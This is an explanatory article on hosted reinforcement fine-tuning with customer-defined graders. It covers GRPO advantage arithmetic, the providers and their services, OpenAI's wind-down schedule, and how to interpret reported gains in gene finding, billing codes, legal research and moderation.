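# Reinforcement fine-tuning services with customer-defined graders

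## How a hosted reinforcement fine-tuning run works

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) further trains a language model on its own sampled answers, making high-scoring answers more likely. In a hosted service, the customer supplies the tasks and a grader, a function that gives each answer a numerical score. A provider such as OpenAI or Amazon runs the training on its own machines. OpenAI previewed its service in December 2024. Typical customers have a specialised task with checkable answers, such as assigning billing codes to a patient's diagnosis or finding passages of case law that support a claim. They don't need their own hardware or reinforcement learning software, but they need to define a good answer precisely enough for a computer to score it.

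A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it uses its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts, to assign a probability to every possible next token. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a chain of thought before its final answer. In the talk *Fine Tuning the Enterprise*, Zi and Hang of OpenAI's fine-tuning team compare the model's context window (the text it can take into account at once) to a scratch pad. The chain of thought consists of ordinary tokens, so further training can change how a model reasons as well as what it concludes.

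### Copying an answer and scoring an attempt

The older method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The customer supplies prompts with ideal answers, and training raises the probability of each token in those answers, given the tokens before it. In *Model-Maxxing*, an OpenAI engineer's workshop for developers, Bigio (2025) called this "just imitation". Imitation works well when the desired change is predictable, as with a house style, fixed output format or set of labels. Hang's example is a model that summarises company filings and must always include revenue and operating margins.

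Supervised fine-tuning works less well when reaching the answer takes many steps of reasoning that nobody has written down. A customer could pay experts to write out their reasoning and add it to the examples. When a member of Bigio's audience proposed something similar, Bigio replied that the model would learn to imitate the experts' thought process whether or not that process helped it.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies questions and a way to check the results. The model generates its own attempts, including the chain of thought, and training raises the probability of the attempts that scored well. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), supervised fine-tuning pushes the model token by token towards one particular text, while reinforcement learning works on whole responses and also supplies negative examples.

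In an early experiment, Luong, Zhang and colleagues (*ReFT*, 2024) trained small open models on mathematics problems, first with a short round of supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. A correct final answer earned 1, a wrong number earned 0.1, and a response with no extractable answer earned 0. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the 7-billion-weight CodeLLAMA model answered 43.6% correctly after supervised fine-tuning alone and 53.3% after the combined method, using the same training questions for both.

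Luong and colleagues also tried a halfway method, in which the model samples its own answers and imitates the correct ones. CodeLLAMA reached only 44.7% that way. Unlike reinforcement learning, the halfway method doesn't use wrong answers or penalize drifting away from the starting model, and those two differences seem to have mattered a great deal for CodeLLAMA. The result was less clear for a second model, Galactica. The two methods almost tied when Galactica reasoned in ordinary language (47.8% against 48.1%), but reinforcement learning led by six points when the model reasoned in Python code.

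### One training step

A step begins when the training program draws a prompt from the customer's dataset. OpenAI's *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, the livestream that introduced the service, used the example of a case report on a patient with a rare genetic disease. The prompt listed which symptoms were present and which were absent, and asked for a ranked list of genes that might be responsible. The dataset also contained the correct gene. The grader receives this reference answer, but the model never does.

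The model next produces several answers to the same prompt. The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has assigned. A complete attempt, including its reasoning, any tool calls and the final answer, is called a rollout.

The grader then scores each final answer. In the gene example, it returned 1 when the correct gene came first on the list, about 0.7 when it came second, and less for each place further down. The grader doesn't score the reasoning separately, so training reinforces or discourages the reasoning according to the score of the answer it led to.

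Finally, the training program compares each score with the group's average and updates the weights to make rollouts above the average more likely and those below it less likely. The updated model then receives the next prompts. According to OpenAI's guide to the service, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, this continues until the training data runs out or the customer stops the job at a checkpoint, a saved version of the model.

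Services process many prompts and generate a lot of text in each step. OpenAI publishes the log of one step from a real 20-step job. Its token counts imply about 500 rollouts, with an average of 3,330 reasoning tokens each. Sampling the rollouts took 227 seconds, and updating the weights took another 402.

A run may also return to the same prompts many times. Days after the preview, Lambert wrote in the Interconnects newsletter article *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses* that supervised fine-tuning normally makes one or two passes over the data, while the reinforcement method makes hundreds or thousands. So many passes would probably lead to memorisation if the model were copying fixed answers, but it produces new attempts on each pass. Lambert reported that research runs at Ai2, a non-profit laboratory, had gone through a few thousand prompts hundreds of thousands of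 times in total without overfitting.

### The arithmetic of an update

The rule for changing the weights belongs to a family of methods called policy gradient, "policy" being the field's word for the model as a chooser of outputs. Lambert gives its general form, which in slightly simplified notation is:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

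θ stands for the weights and J for the expected reward, which training is meant to increase. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the model gives to token aₜ after the text sₜ, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely. The advantage, A, sets the size and sign of the move. A positive advantage makes the tokens of a rollout more likely, a negative one makes them less likely, and an advantage of zero has no effect on them. 𝔼 means an average over sampled rollouts. If the text came from the customer's file instead of the model, and A were always 1, the formula would describe supervised fine-tuning.

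The raw score makes a poor advantage. Suppose a grader gives 0.6 to weak answers and 0.9 to strong ones. Using those numbers directly would push up both kinds, and the lead of the strong answers would emerge only slowly from the noise. Methods therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the score to expect on that prompt. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm in the ReFT experiments, trains a second network to predict it. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, objected that this network is usually about as large as the model itself and takes up a lot of memory and computation. Their alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), takes the baseline from the other answers to the same prompt. For answer i in a group of G answers with scores r₁ to r_G:

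$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

If one of four answers to the gene question puts the right gene first and the other three miss it altogether, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread, is 0.43. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) calculates it by dividing the sum of squared differences from the mean by the number of answers, then taking the square root. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each of the others has −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. The table applies the same formula to other groups of four.

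| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 1, 0.7, 0, 0 | 0.425 | 0.44 | +1.31, +0.63, −0.97, −0.97 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.825 | 0.043 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | no signal |

The first two rows show that a rare success counts for more than a common one. In the third group, partial credit lets the model learn that second place is better than a complete miss. The fourth row is more worrying because its scores differ by only a tenth of a point, yet dividing by the standard deviation produces exactly the same advantages as one success among three failures. If that tenth of a point is noise in the grader, training reinforces the noise as strongly as a real success. A later variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.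 *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives avoiding a biased gradient estimate as the reason, but the change also shrinks the advantages in the fourth row to +0.075 and −0.025.

If all four answers get the same score, whether all are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from them because no score differs from the average. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* warns customers that there is no training signal if every answer gets the minimum or the maximum score. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

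Larger groups are more likely to be mixed. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, about 19% of groups of four attempts will include at least one success, compared with about 96% of groups of 64, the size Shao and colleagues used. Larger groups therefore make hard prompts more useful for training, but they cost more to sample.

The full GRPO method also has two mechanisms that restrain changes to the model. The first limits how far a single batch can move the probability of any token. PPO has the same limit, which Luong and colleagues set to 0.2. At that setting, a token in a good answer that starts at a probability of 10% gets no further push from that batch once it reaches 12%. The second is a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference copy. Lambert notes that many teams training reasoning models now turn this penalty off.

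In its basic form, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. A pointless detour in the one successful answer above therefore gets +1.73, just like the step that solved the problem. The method needs many rollouts to separate useful steps from useless ones, because a habit that appears equally often in good and bad rollouts is reinforced in some and discouraged in others. Zi and Hang call this separation "credit assignment" and consider it central to training models that use tools. Shao and colleagues also tested a version that scores each reasoning step separately, but it requires a second model able to judge the steps.

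A provider may not use this exact arithmetic. The Amazon Web Services documentation, *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, names GRPO as the algorithm. OpenAI's guide mentions only "policy-gradient updates". When an attendee asked for details, Bigio declined to give them, except to say that the algorithm was very similar to the one behind OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. Both companies have published the sequence of sampling, grading and updating, but OpenAI has not published its formula for the advantage.

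### Where the name and the method came from

*Learning Without Critics?* (2025) traces policy-gradient methods to REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. The name "Reinforced Fine-Tuning" is more recent. Luong and colleagues at ByteDance Research used it for their method in January 2024. GRPO followed a month later in *DeepSeekMath*, where Shao and colleagues used it to train a model with 7 billion weights on about 144,000 questions. The model's accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

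OpenAI's presenters used the name "reinforcement fine-tuning" that December without mentioning the ByteDance paper, so the two names are linked only by their similarity. Later writers have conflated them. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists the ByteDance method as "reinforcement fine-tuning", and *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025) extends "reinforced fine-tuning" to four families of algorithms. Interconnects describes Ai2's "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" as extremely similar to OpenAI's service, down to the data format and the type of optimizer, though the names differ.

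### Who controls what

The customer of a hosted service decides what the model practises on and what counts as success by supplying the prompts, reference answers and grader. The customer also supplies a validation set, a group of tasks kept out of training and used to track progress, and can adjust a few settings. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference for programmers lists seven settings for reinforcement jobs, including the batch size, a compute multiplier and the interval between evaluations. It also describes commands to test a grader before training and to pause, resume or cancel a job.

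The provider keeps the algorithm, the hardware and the weights. Bigio explained that OpenAI uses low-rank adaptation, which leaves most of the base model (the provider's model before fine-tuning) unchanged and produces a small additional component. OpenAI loads that component whenever the customer calls the model. The customer gets a model name to use through OpenAI's API, and the fine-tuned model remains available only until OpenAI retires the base model. The customer can reuse the prompts and the grader with another model. Hang advises keeping the grader and tools and running the training again when a better base model arrives.

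The provider also decides whether the customer may use the trained model. When a customer starts a job, OpenAI automatically screens the training data, and training begins only if the data passes. After training, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories of harmful output, including harassment, instructions for self-harm and advice on illicit acts. If too many test cases fail in any category, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which category was responsible. These tests check for general harms, not whether the grader measured what its author intended. Bigio said the training is "gonna maximize whatever this grader says is good." OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations.

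Control over the data varies with the provider and the contract. AWS promises on its news blog that training data and custom models stay private and are not used to improve the models it offers the public. OpenAI offers a special price for using the fine-tuned model to customers who agree to share their evaluation and fine-tuning data. Lambert speculated in 2024 that OpenAI might train later reasoning models on tasks from many customers, which together could become a valuable dataset. A customer whose prompts and grader contain years of expert judgment has reason to read the data terms before uploading anything.

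## Choosing a service: what has been offered and what is closing

OpenAI no longer lets new customers start reinforcement fine-tuning jobs, and its existing customers seem to have had no public reasoning model left to train since late October 2026. Microsoft has sold a very similar service on the same models. Amazon, Thinking Machines Lab, Together AI and Fireworks AI sell versions that run mostly on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The services differ mainly in how much of the training program the customer writes and how long the trained model is likely to last.

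### From research program to private beta

OpenAI introduced reinforcement fine-tuning on December 6, 2024 as a research program. OpenAI named mathematics, science, law, health care and finance as likely fields.

General release followed in May 2025, with a single base model, o4-mini. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates*, a post on its developer forum, described this as the first chance for developers to fine-tune one of the company's reasoning models. Only organizations that had verified their identity could use the service, and one forum user complained that verification meant handing over government ID. Maginative's *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API* reported that supervised fine-tuning of a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, opened to every paying developer at the same time.

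The 2025 service limited each task to a single exchange, with one prompt and one answer, so the model couldn't practise a conversation with a person or a series of actions in a piece of software. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, an outside account, rated o4-mini as reasonably capable on narrow tasks with checkable answers, such as coding, and found the graders general enough for most purposes.

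Forum users soon ran into the same limits. One wanted a grader to call scoring models running on Microsoft's Azure cloud, but OpenAI's Python graders had no network access. Staff replied that OpenAI didn't yet support external graders, although customers could use a model they had fine-tuned on OpenAI's platform as a grader. Multi-turn training was also unavailable.

OpenAI addressed part of this in October 2025, when *Introducing AgentKit* announced a private beta of reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5, a larger model, with custom tool calls and custom graders. OpenAI calls training with the customer's tools Agent RFT. The company was working with dozens of customers to refine it before a wider release, but its public guide still lists o4-mini as the only supported model.

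### How OpenAI closed the service

On April 22, 2026, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would retire o4-mini. About two weeks later, it began closing its whole self-serve fine-tuning platform, including supervised fine-tuning. The dates below come from the August 2026 and mid-November versions of *Deprecations*, OpenAI's public list of retirements.

| Date | What ends |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | New jobs for organizations that have never fine-tuned a model |
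| July 2, 2026 | New jobs for organizations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| October 23, 2026 | o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions; also o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.1 nano |
| November 30, 2026 | The Evals platform, where customers test models and graders |
| December 11, 2026 | GPT-5 and o3, with any fine-tuned versions |
| January 6, 2027 | New fine-tuning jobs for everyone |
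| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions, with any fine-tuned versions |

OpenAI appears to have retired o4-mini on October 23, as scheduled. By mid-November it had removed o4-mini and the other models due that day from its list of upcoming retirements, while the models due in December were still listed. Evals had become read-only, as planned, and was still due to close on November 30. OpenAI directs Evals users to Promptfoo, another evaluation tool.

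October 23 matters much more than January 6 for reinforcement fine-tuning because, with o4-mini gone, customers who still had permission to create jobs had no public base model to use. The January date mainly affects supervised fine-tuning, and even there the extra time is of little use, since a customer who finishes training a GPT-4.1 model on January 5 can use it for only nine days.

Customers in the GPT-5 beta face an even earlier cut-off, because any model they trained on the original GPT-5 will shut down with it on December 11. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, and refers them to its sales team.

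The length of notice has varied too. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster retirement. Customers of o4-mini got that, but GPT-4.1 customers got three months, from October 14 to January 14. In May, a participant in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* had told a worried developer that GPT-4.1 would probably come with six months' warning. When relying on a closed model, it is probably safer to plan for less notice than the published minimum.

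### OpenAI's reasons and the objections

OpenAI explained the closure in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 "are much better at following instructions and formats than prior models," that prompting had become cheaper and faster than fine-tuning, and that fewer uses now required training. OpenAI will add no new models or features during the wind-down.

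This argument is stronger against supervised fine-tuning than against reinforcement fine-tuning. A newer model may well pick up a format or house style from a prompt. But if a model understands the task and still gets the answer wrong, better instruction-following won't help, although better reasoning might.

Low demand for the reinforcement service would also be hard to interpret, because the public could train only o4-mini, a model from April 2025. By 2026 many customers may have found that a newer model with a careful prompt did better than a fine-tuned o4-mini. If so, OpenAI could have responded by opening a newer base model to training. The closure also reversed a promise in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) to keep investing in more ways to customize its models. The closure notice now appears at the top of that announcement.

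Sawers quotes two outsiders with different views on fine-tuning. Rinat Abdullin, who runs the AI consultancy BitGN, told followers that it works but is too expensive, slow and risky compared with giving a leading model the right context and tools. Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that monitors AI systems, says a few companies, such as the coding-tool makers Cursor and Cognition, train models more than ever with their own specialists and hardware. Voss thinks most others now improve the prompts, tools and tests around a model without changing the model itself.

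In *One Year of Tinker* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab, which sells training services, argues instead that few companies customized models because no platform was versatile, reliable, fast and cheap enough. Its sales depend on that being true, just as OpenAI benefits when customers move to its newer models.

Developers' complaints were more practical. The one who had worried about GPT-4.1 asked whether the money spent on training would be lost when the base model retired, and the answer was, in effect, yes. Others in the same thread objected to rising prices for new models, and one guessed that OpenAI was short of computing power. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a developer who creates characters with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 wrote that prompts and retrieved documents hadn't produced a consistent personality. The person who posted the closure email in *OpenAI’s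 self-serve fine-tuning availability* thought OpenAI was giving up the main attraction of its platform. These few anecdotes show that some customers didn't regard prompting as a replacement for fine-tuning, though the only one that describes a specific use concerns supervised fine-tuning.

### When the grader retires

Moving a job to another model or provider is harder when the grader is a language model. The worked example in OpenAI's guide uses an August 2024 version of GPT-4o to score explanations, and that version retires on January 14, 2027. A replacement may give different scores with the same instructions, which would change the reward.

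The guide illustrates the problem with a model that answers questions about a fictional company's security policy. Half of the reward depends on choosing the right label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and half on the explanation. An explanation that covers the policy fully scores 1, while one that leaves out a minor detail scores 0.75. If both answers have the right label, their total rewards are 1 and 0.875.

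Suppose two answers in a group of four are complete and two leave out a detail. The GRPO formula gives the complete answers an advantage of +1 and the incomplete ones −1, so training teaches the model to include the detail. If the replacement grader is slightly more lenient and gives all four explanations full marks, every answer earns 1 and the group provides no training signal. The new run might finish with a higher average reward but produce a model that leaves out more details.

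Model retirements may also affect Microsoft's customers. In its documentation and announcements, Microsoft has named five models for use as graders: the same GPT-4o version, o3-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. OpenAI will have retired all five on its platform by January 14, but Microsoft's dates may differ.

Before a grader model is retired, a customer can have it score a few hundred saved answers. The customer can then run the replacement on the same answers, check whether it ranks them differently, and adjust the grading prompt before paying for a new training run. Another option is an open-weight grader, since the customer can keep a copy. Graders written as ordinary code don't depend on a model that could be withdrawn.

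### Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, first offered reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini in two regions, one in the eastern United States and one in Sweden. By April 16, 2026, customers could start jobs from 13 regions and train models to call tools (Microsoft, 2026). Six days later, OpenAI announced that it would retire o4-mini.

In May 2026 Microsoft's documentation still listed o4-mini as generally available and GPT-5 as a private preview that might not be open to every subscriber. Customers could score answers with text comparison, Python code, a model grader or a combination of these. Microsoft was also previewing a grader that calls a web address chosen by the customer, a feature the forum user with scoring models on Azure had requested from OpenAI.

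Fine-tuning on Foundry may continue after OpenAI's October shutdown, because Microsoft has kept some OpenAI models available for fine-tuning longer than OpenAI has. It extended GPT-4o fine-tuning for existing customers and advertised itself as the only provider from April 2026. In 2025, Microsoft also said it would keep running fine-tuned models for a time after their base models retired. A new customer should still get the current retirement dates for o4-mini and GPT-5 in writing before paying experts to prepare data.

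Foundry is the easiest service to switch to for a former OpenAI customer who can get access. Foundry and OpenAI use the same names for the main grader types and the same format for inserting reference answers into them, so a simple grader should need little rewriting.

### Amazon's two services

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers two different products. The simpler one is part of Bedrock, its service for running models from several companies. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average* (2025) announced this product on December 3, 2025, with Amazon's Nova 2 Lite as the only base model. In February 2026, Amazon added two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B from the Chinese company Alibaba. Customers can therefore still use reinforcement fine-tuning on an OpenAI model, but only through Amazon.

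On Bedrock, the customer supplies prompts, which can come from logs of earlier model calls. The grader is either a second model with scoring instructions or the customer's own code on Lambda, an AWS service that runs small programs on demand. AWS advises customers to minimize the grader's calls to outside services, which implies that such calls are possible. AWS handles the rest of the training loop. Its published description covers prompts, responses and scores, but includes no step in which the model calls the customer's tools.

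The second product, on AWS's SageMaker platform, is for that kind of work. According to Le Fil IA's *Affiner un agent de recherche par apprentissage par renforcement multi-tours* (October 2026), a French news summary, the product treats a task as a series of decisions. A research assistant, for example, chooses what to search for, reads the results and decides whether to search again. The customer defines the rewards, the conversation format and the loop that runs the tools, while AWS supplies the hardware and a choice of training algorithms, including PPO and GRPO.

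To save time, SageMaker generates new rollouts while it is still updating the model on earlier ones. Some rollouts therefore come from a slightly outdated version of the model, and AWS limits how outdated they can be. Customers can inspect individual rollouts, continue training in a later job and evaluate the trained model before deploying it on SageMaker or Bedrock.

### Tinker, Together and Fireworks

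Thinking Machines Lab launched its training service, Tinker, in October 2025. It began with 14 text-only models from the Qwen and Llama families and has since added more than 20, most of which also accept images. They range from 4 billion to 1 trillion weights and include the company's own Inkling.

Tinker has no training job to fill in and submit. The customer writes a program that runs on the customer's own computer and calls four functions on Tinker's machines. For the rare-disease task, one training step would go like this:

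1. The program sends a case report to `sample`, which returns several ranked lists of genes.
2. The customer's own code compares each list with the correct gene, gives it a score and calculates the advantages.
3. The program sends the answers and their advantages to `forward_backward`, which works out how each weight should change.
4. A call to `optim_step` makes the change.

The program also periodically calls `save_state` to save the training state so that an interrupted run can resume.

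Because the customer controls the second step, the grader can use a private database, a laboratory simulation or another company's model. The customer can also change the arithmetic, for example by leaving out the division by the standard deviation if they are worried about noise in the grader. OpenAI never offered that choice. For a task with tools, the program can call `sample`, run the search that the model requested, add the results to the text and call `sample` again.

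Together AI's *Together Post-Training* describes a similar arrangement for open-weight models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi. Customers write the training loop and Together runs the hardware. Together also sells a simpler managed service, but only for supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Customers who want to train against their own grader therefore have to write the loop themselves.

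Fireworks AI, another company that hosts open-weight models, has offered managed reinforcement fine-tuning since 2025. Customers write the grader as a Python function. The service may suit those who want an open model without writing the training loop.

Google and Anthropic don't seem to have a close equivalent. Sawers notes that companies can still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Google's cloud and Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock, but mentions no customer-defined grader for either. Bedrock does not offer reinforcement fine-tuning for Claude, which is missing from AWS's list of supported models.

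### The main services compared

| Service | Base models | Grader | Tool calls in training | Who writes the training loop | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (no public base model left) | o4-mini; GPT-5 in private beta | Text comparison, Python, model grader or a mix | GPT-5 beta only | OpenAI | OpenAI keeps them |
| Microsoft Foundry (May 2026) | o4-mini; GPT-5 in private preview | As at OpenAI, plus a web address in preview | Yes | Microsoft | Microsoft hosts them |
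| Amazon Bedrock (August 2026) | Nova 2 Lite, gpt-oss-20B, Qwen3 32B | Customer's code on Lambda, or model grader | No such step in AWS's description | AWS | AWS hosts them |
| Amazon SageMaker, multi-turn (October 2026) | Check AWS's current list | Customer's own rewards | Yes | AWS; the customer writes the tool loop | Run on SageMaker or Bedrock |
| Tinker (October 2026) | Open-weight models with 4 billion to 1 trillion weights | Any code the customer can run | Yes, through the customer's code | Customer | Tinker stores them; customer owns its content |
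| Together Post-Training | Qwen, GLM, Kimi and other open-weight models | Customer's code | Yes, if the customer's loop runs them | Customer | Customer owns the model |

### A managed job or a programmable loop

A managed job suits a customer with a clear grader and no machine learning engineers. For example, a hospital group might want a model to assign billing codes. It has past cases with agreed codes, and a few lines of Python can check an answer. Bedrock can run the training from those cases and that code. Writing its own training loop would add weeks of work and probably wouldn't improve the result much.

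But the customer gives up a good deal of control. The hospital can't switch to another algorithm if the reward stops rising, and it can only use the base models the provider offers. OpenAI's public service offered only one model in the about 17 months it ran.

A programmable loop makes sense when the grader or the task won't fit the provider's form. A chip designer may need to run each proposed circuit through a simulator on the company's own network. A research team may want to test several ways of calculating the advantage. Both need someone who can write the program and notice when it is wrong. If the code subtracts each score from the average instead of the reverse, every advantage has the wrong sign and the model learns to give worse answers. Customers are less likely to make this kind of mistake if they start from Tinker's published examples for mathematics, coding and search agents,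 which already work.

Many customers will fall between these cases. A company that wants to train an agent on its own tools, but has nobody to maintain a reinforcement learning algorithm, could start with SageMaker. It would write the tools and the reward, which it understands best, and leave the model updates to AWS.

Open weights also offer some protection when a provider retires a model. If a provider drops Qwen3 32B, the base model remains available elsewhere. If training produced only a small add-on component, a customer who has a copy of it can load it onto the same base model at another company. By contrast, nobody outside OpenAI and Microsoft can run a model based on o4-mini once OpenAI withdraws it.

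That protection depends on having the copy. Together AI promises "custom models you own", and Thinking Machines Lab tells customers that they own all their content on Tinker and that the company never trains on it. Ownership is useful only if the customer can download the weights in a format that other software can read. This is worth testing with a short training run on a few dozen tasks, then downloading the model, loading it on another machine and checking that it gives the same scores.

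## Results reported in medicine, law, tax and finance

Companies that published both starting and final scores for reinforcement fine-tuning on professional work reported overall gains of about 4 to 18 percentage points. Almost all of these results come from OpenAI or the customer. No outside group appears to have tested the customers' trained models, and no peer-reviewed study of them seems to exist. Most of the figures below come from the customer stories in OpenAI's *Libraries*, a text file of its developer documentation.

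### Reading a reported gain

A buyer can ask six questions about a figure like "20% better":

1. Is the gain relative to the starting score, or is it in percentage points?
2. How many cases did the test include, and how did the company choose them?
3. How often do experts agree on the right answer?
4. Did the base model have a good prompt and the same tools?
5. Did the grader that trained the model also judge the result?
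6. Does a newer base model now do as well without training?

The first question makes a big difference to the result from SafetyKit, a company that helps others enforce their content rules. SafetyKit trained o3-mini to make moderation decisions that involve several steps of policy logic, and its F1 score rose from 86% to 90%. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's answers that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct answers that it finds:

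$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a patient's visit calls for four billing codes and the model suggests five, three of them right, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67.

SafetyKit's score rose from 86% to 90%, a gain of 4 percentage points, or about 5% of the starting score. The shortfall from a perfect score fell from 14 points to 10, a cut of about 29%. A vendor could accurately use any of these three figures on a sales page.

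The table shows the same calculation for three other results: a gene-finding test with Berkeley Lab, medical coding at Ambience Healthcare, and legal research at Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers.

| Customer and measure | Before | After | Gain in points | Relative gain | Cut in shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab, correct gene ranked first | 17.7% | 31% | 13 | 75% | 16% |
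| Ambience, F1 on billing codes | 0.39 | 0.57 | 18 | 46% | 30% |
| Harvey, F1 on quoted passages | 0.563 | 0.6765 | 11 | 20% | 26% |
| SafetyKit, F1 on moderation | 86% | 90% | 4 | 5% | 29% |

SafetyKit and Ambience closed about the same share of the gap to a perfect score, but Ambience's relative gain is ten times as large because its model started much lower. The same increase in points gives a larger relative gain when the starting score is low, and closes a larger share of the gap when it is high. The raw scores before and after fine-tuning are therefore the most useful figures to request.

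OpenAI doesn't give the size of SafetyKit's test or describe its grader. A gain of 4 points could easily be luck on a test of 200 posts, but almost certainly not on one of 20,000. Elsewhere in the same documentation, SafetyKit reports that GPT-4o got 50% of its hardest image classification tasks right and o1 got 88%, with no other change to its system. The tasks differ, but this 38-point gain from changing the base model is much larger than the 4-point gain from fine-tuning on moderation decisions.

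### Finding the gene behind a rare disease

The rare-disease task in OpenAI's first demonstration came from Justin Reese, a computational biologist at Berkeley Lab. With colleagues at the Charité hospital in Germany and the Monarch Initiative, a research group, Reese had collected symptoms and the genes responsible from hundreds of published case reports. OpenAI trained o1-mini on about 1,100 cases. The validation set shared no correct genes with the training set, so the model couldn't do well on it by memorizing which symptoms go with which gene.

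On a test of about 200 cases, o1-mini ranked the correct gene first 17.7% of the time before training and 31% of the time after. The larger and more expensive o1 did so 25% of the time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to build specialized AI models for complex domains*, the trained model included the correct gene somewhere in its list in up to 45% of cases.

The improvement over the original o1-mini is probably real. Treating the two scores as separate samples of 200 gives a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 22 points for the gain. The lead over o1, about 12 patients, is much less certain, since the same calculation gives a range from 3 points worse to 15 points better. Both models answered the same cases, so a patient-by-patient comparison could narrow that range, but OpenAI showed only the totals.

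Reese said during the demonstration that there was no like-for-like comparison with existing software, which normally works from a patient's DNA as well as the symptoms. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025) have since made part of that comparison in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*. They gave seven language models and an established program called Exomiser the symptoms of 5,213 patients with known diagnoses. Exomiser ranked the right disease first in 35.5% of cases, and the best language model, o1-preview, did so in 23.6%.

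These figures don't show whether Exomiser would beat the trained o1-mini, because Reese and colleagues didn't fine-tune any of the models and their benchmark asked for diseases rather than genes. They argue that naming the gene is harder, since one gene can cause several diseases and one disease can have several possible genes. Some of the team belong to the Monarch Initiative, which developed Exomiser. But the benchmark does show that o1 was a weak baseline for judging a clinical tool. In an earlier test with DNA data from 4,877 solved cases, Exomiser put the correct gene first 82.6% of the time. A laboratory that already has its patients' sequences would want the trained model to beat that figure.

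*Recreating OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning demo with Llama models* (2025) attempted to rebuild the demonstration with open-weight models, and its results show how much the baseline prompt matters. It used a related task, ranking candidate genes from one region of the genome by how likely they are to be responsible for a given disease. Training on about 600 examples, with $50 of computing, raised the accuracy of a Llama model with 8 billion weights from 24% to 50%. A Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 48%, a difference too small to matter on a test of about 270 cases.

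The small model's starting score was misleadingly low because in 36% of cases it reasoned for so long that it ran out of tokens before naming any genes. An instruction to reason in 200 words or less almost eliminated the problem and raised the untrained model's score to 38%. One line in the prompt therefore achieved more than half of the apparent gain from training. The remaining 12 points are still a useful improvement, but much smaller than the apparent doubling of accuracy.

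OpenAI doesn't appear to have rerun the 2024 test on a current model. A later OpenAI study used a reasoning model with existing genomic software to connect each patient's symptoms with the genetic evidence. According to an OpenAI forum event, its leads resulted in 18 diagnoses across 376 cases. The study counted new diagnoses rather than how often the model ranked a known gene first, so its result can't be compared with the 31%.

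### Medical billing codes

Ambience Healthcare makes software that listens to a doctor's visit and drafts the notes. It also suggests codes from ICD-10, a classification with about 70,000 entries that American hospitals use to bill insurers. Ambience fine-tuned o3-mini to choose those codes from the conversation and the patient's record. On a test of hundreds of visits, the original model scored an F1 of 0.39, physicians scored 0.45 and the trained model scored 0.57.

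The trained model scored 0.57 and physicians scored 0.45. Ambience Healthcare (2025) announced this as a 27% improvement over physicians, while OpenAI described it as a lead of 12 points, and both figures are correct. Training raised the model's own score by 18 points. Both companies also wrote that the model could remove about a quarter of physicians' coding errors. That is a slight overstatement, because the model's shortfall from a perfect score was 0.43, which is 22% smaller than the physicians' 0.55.

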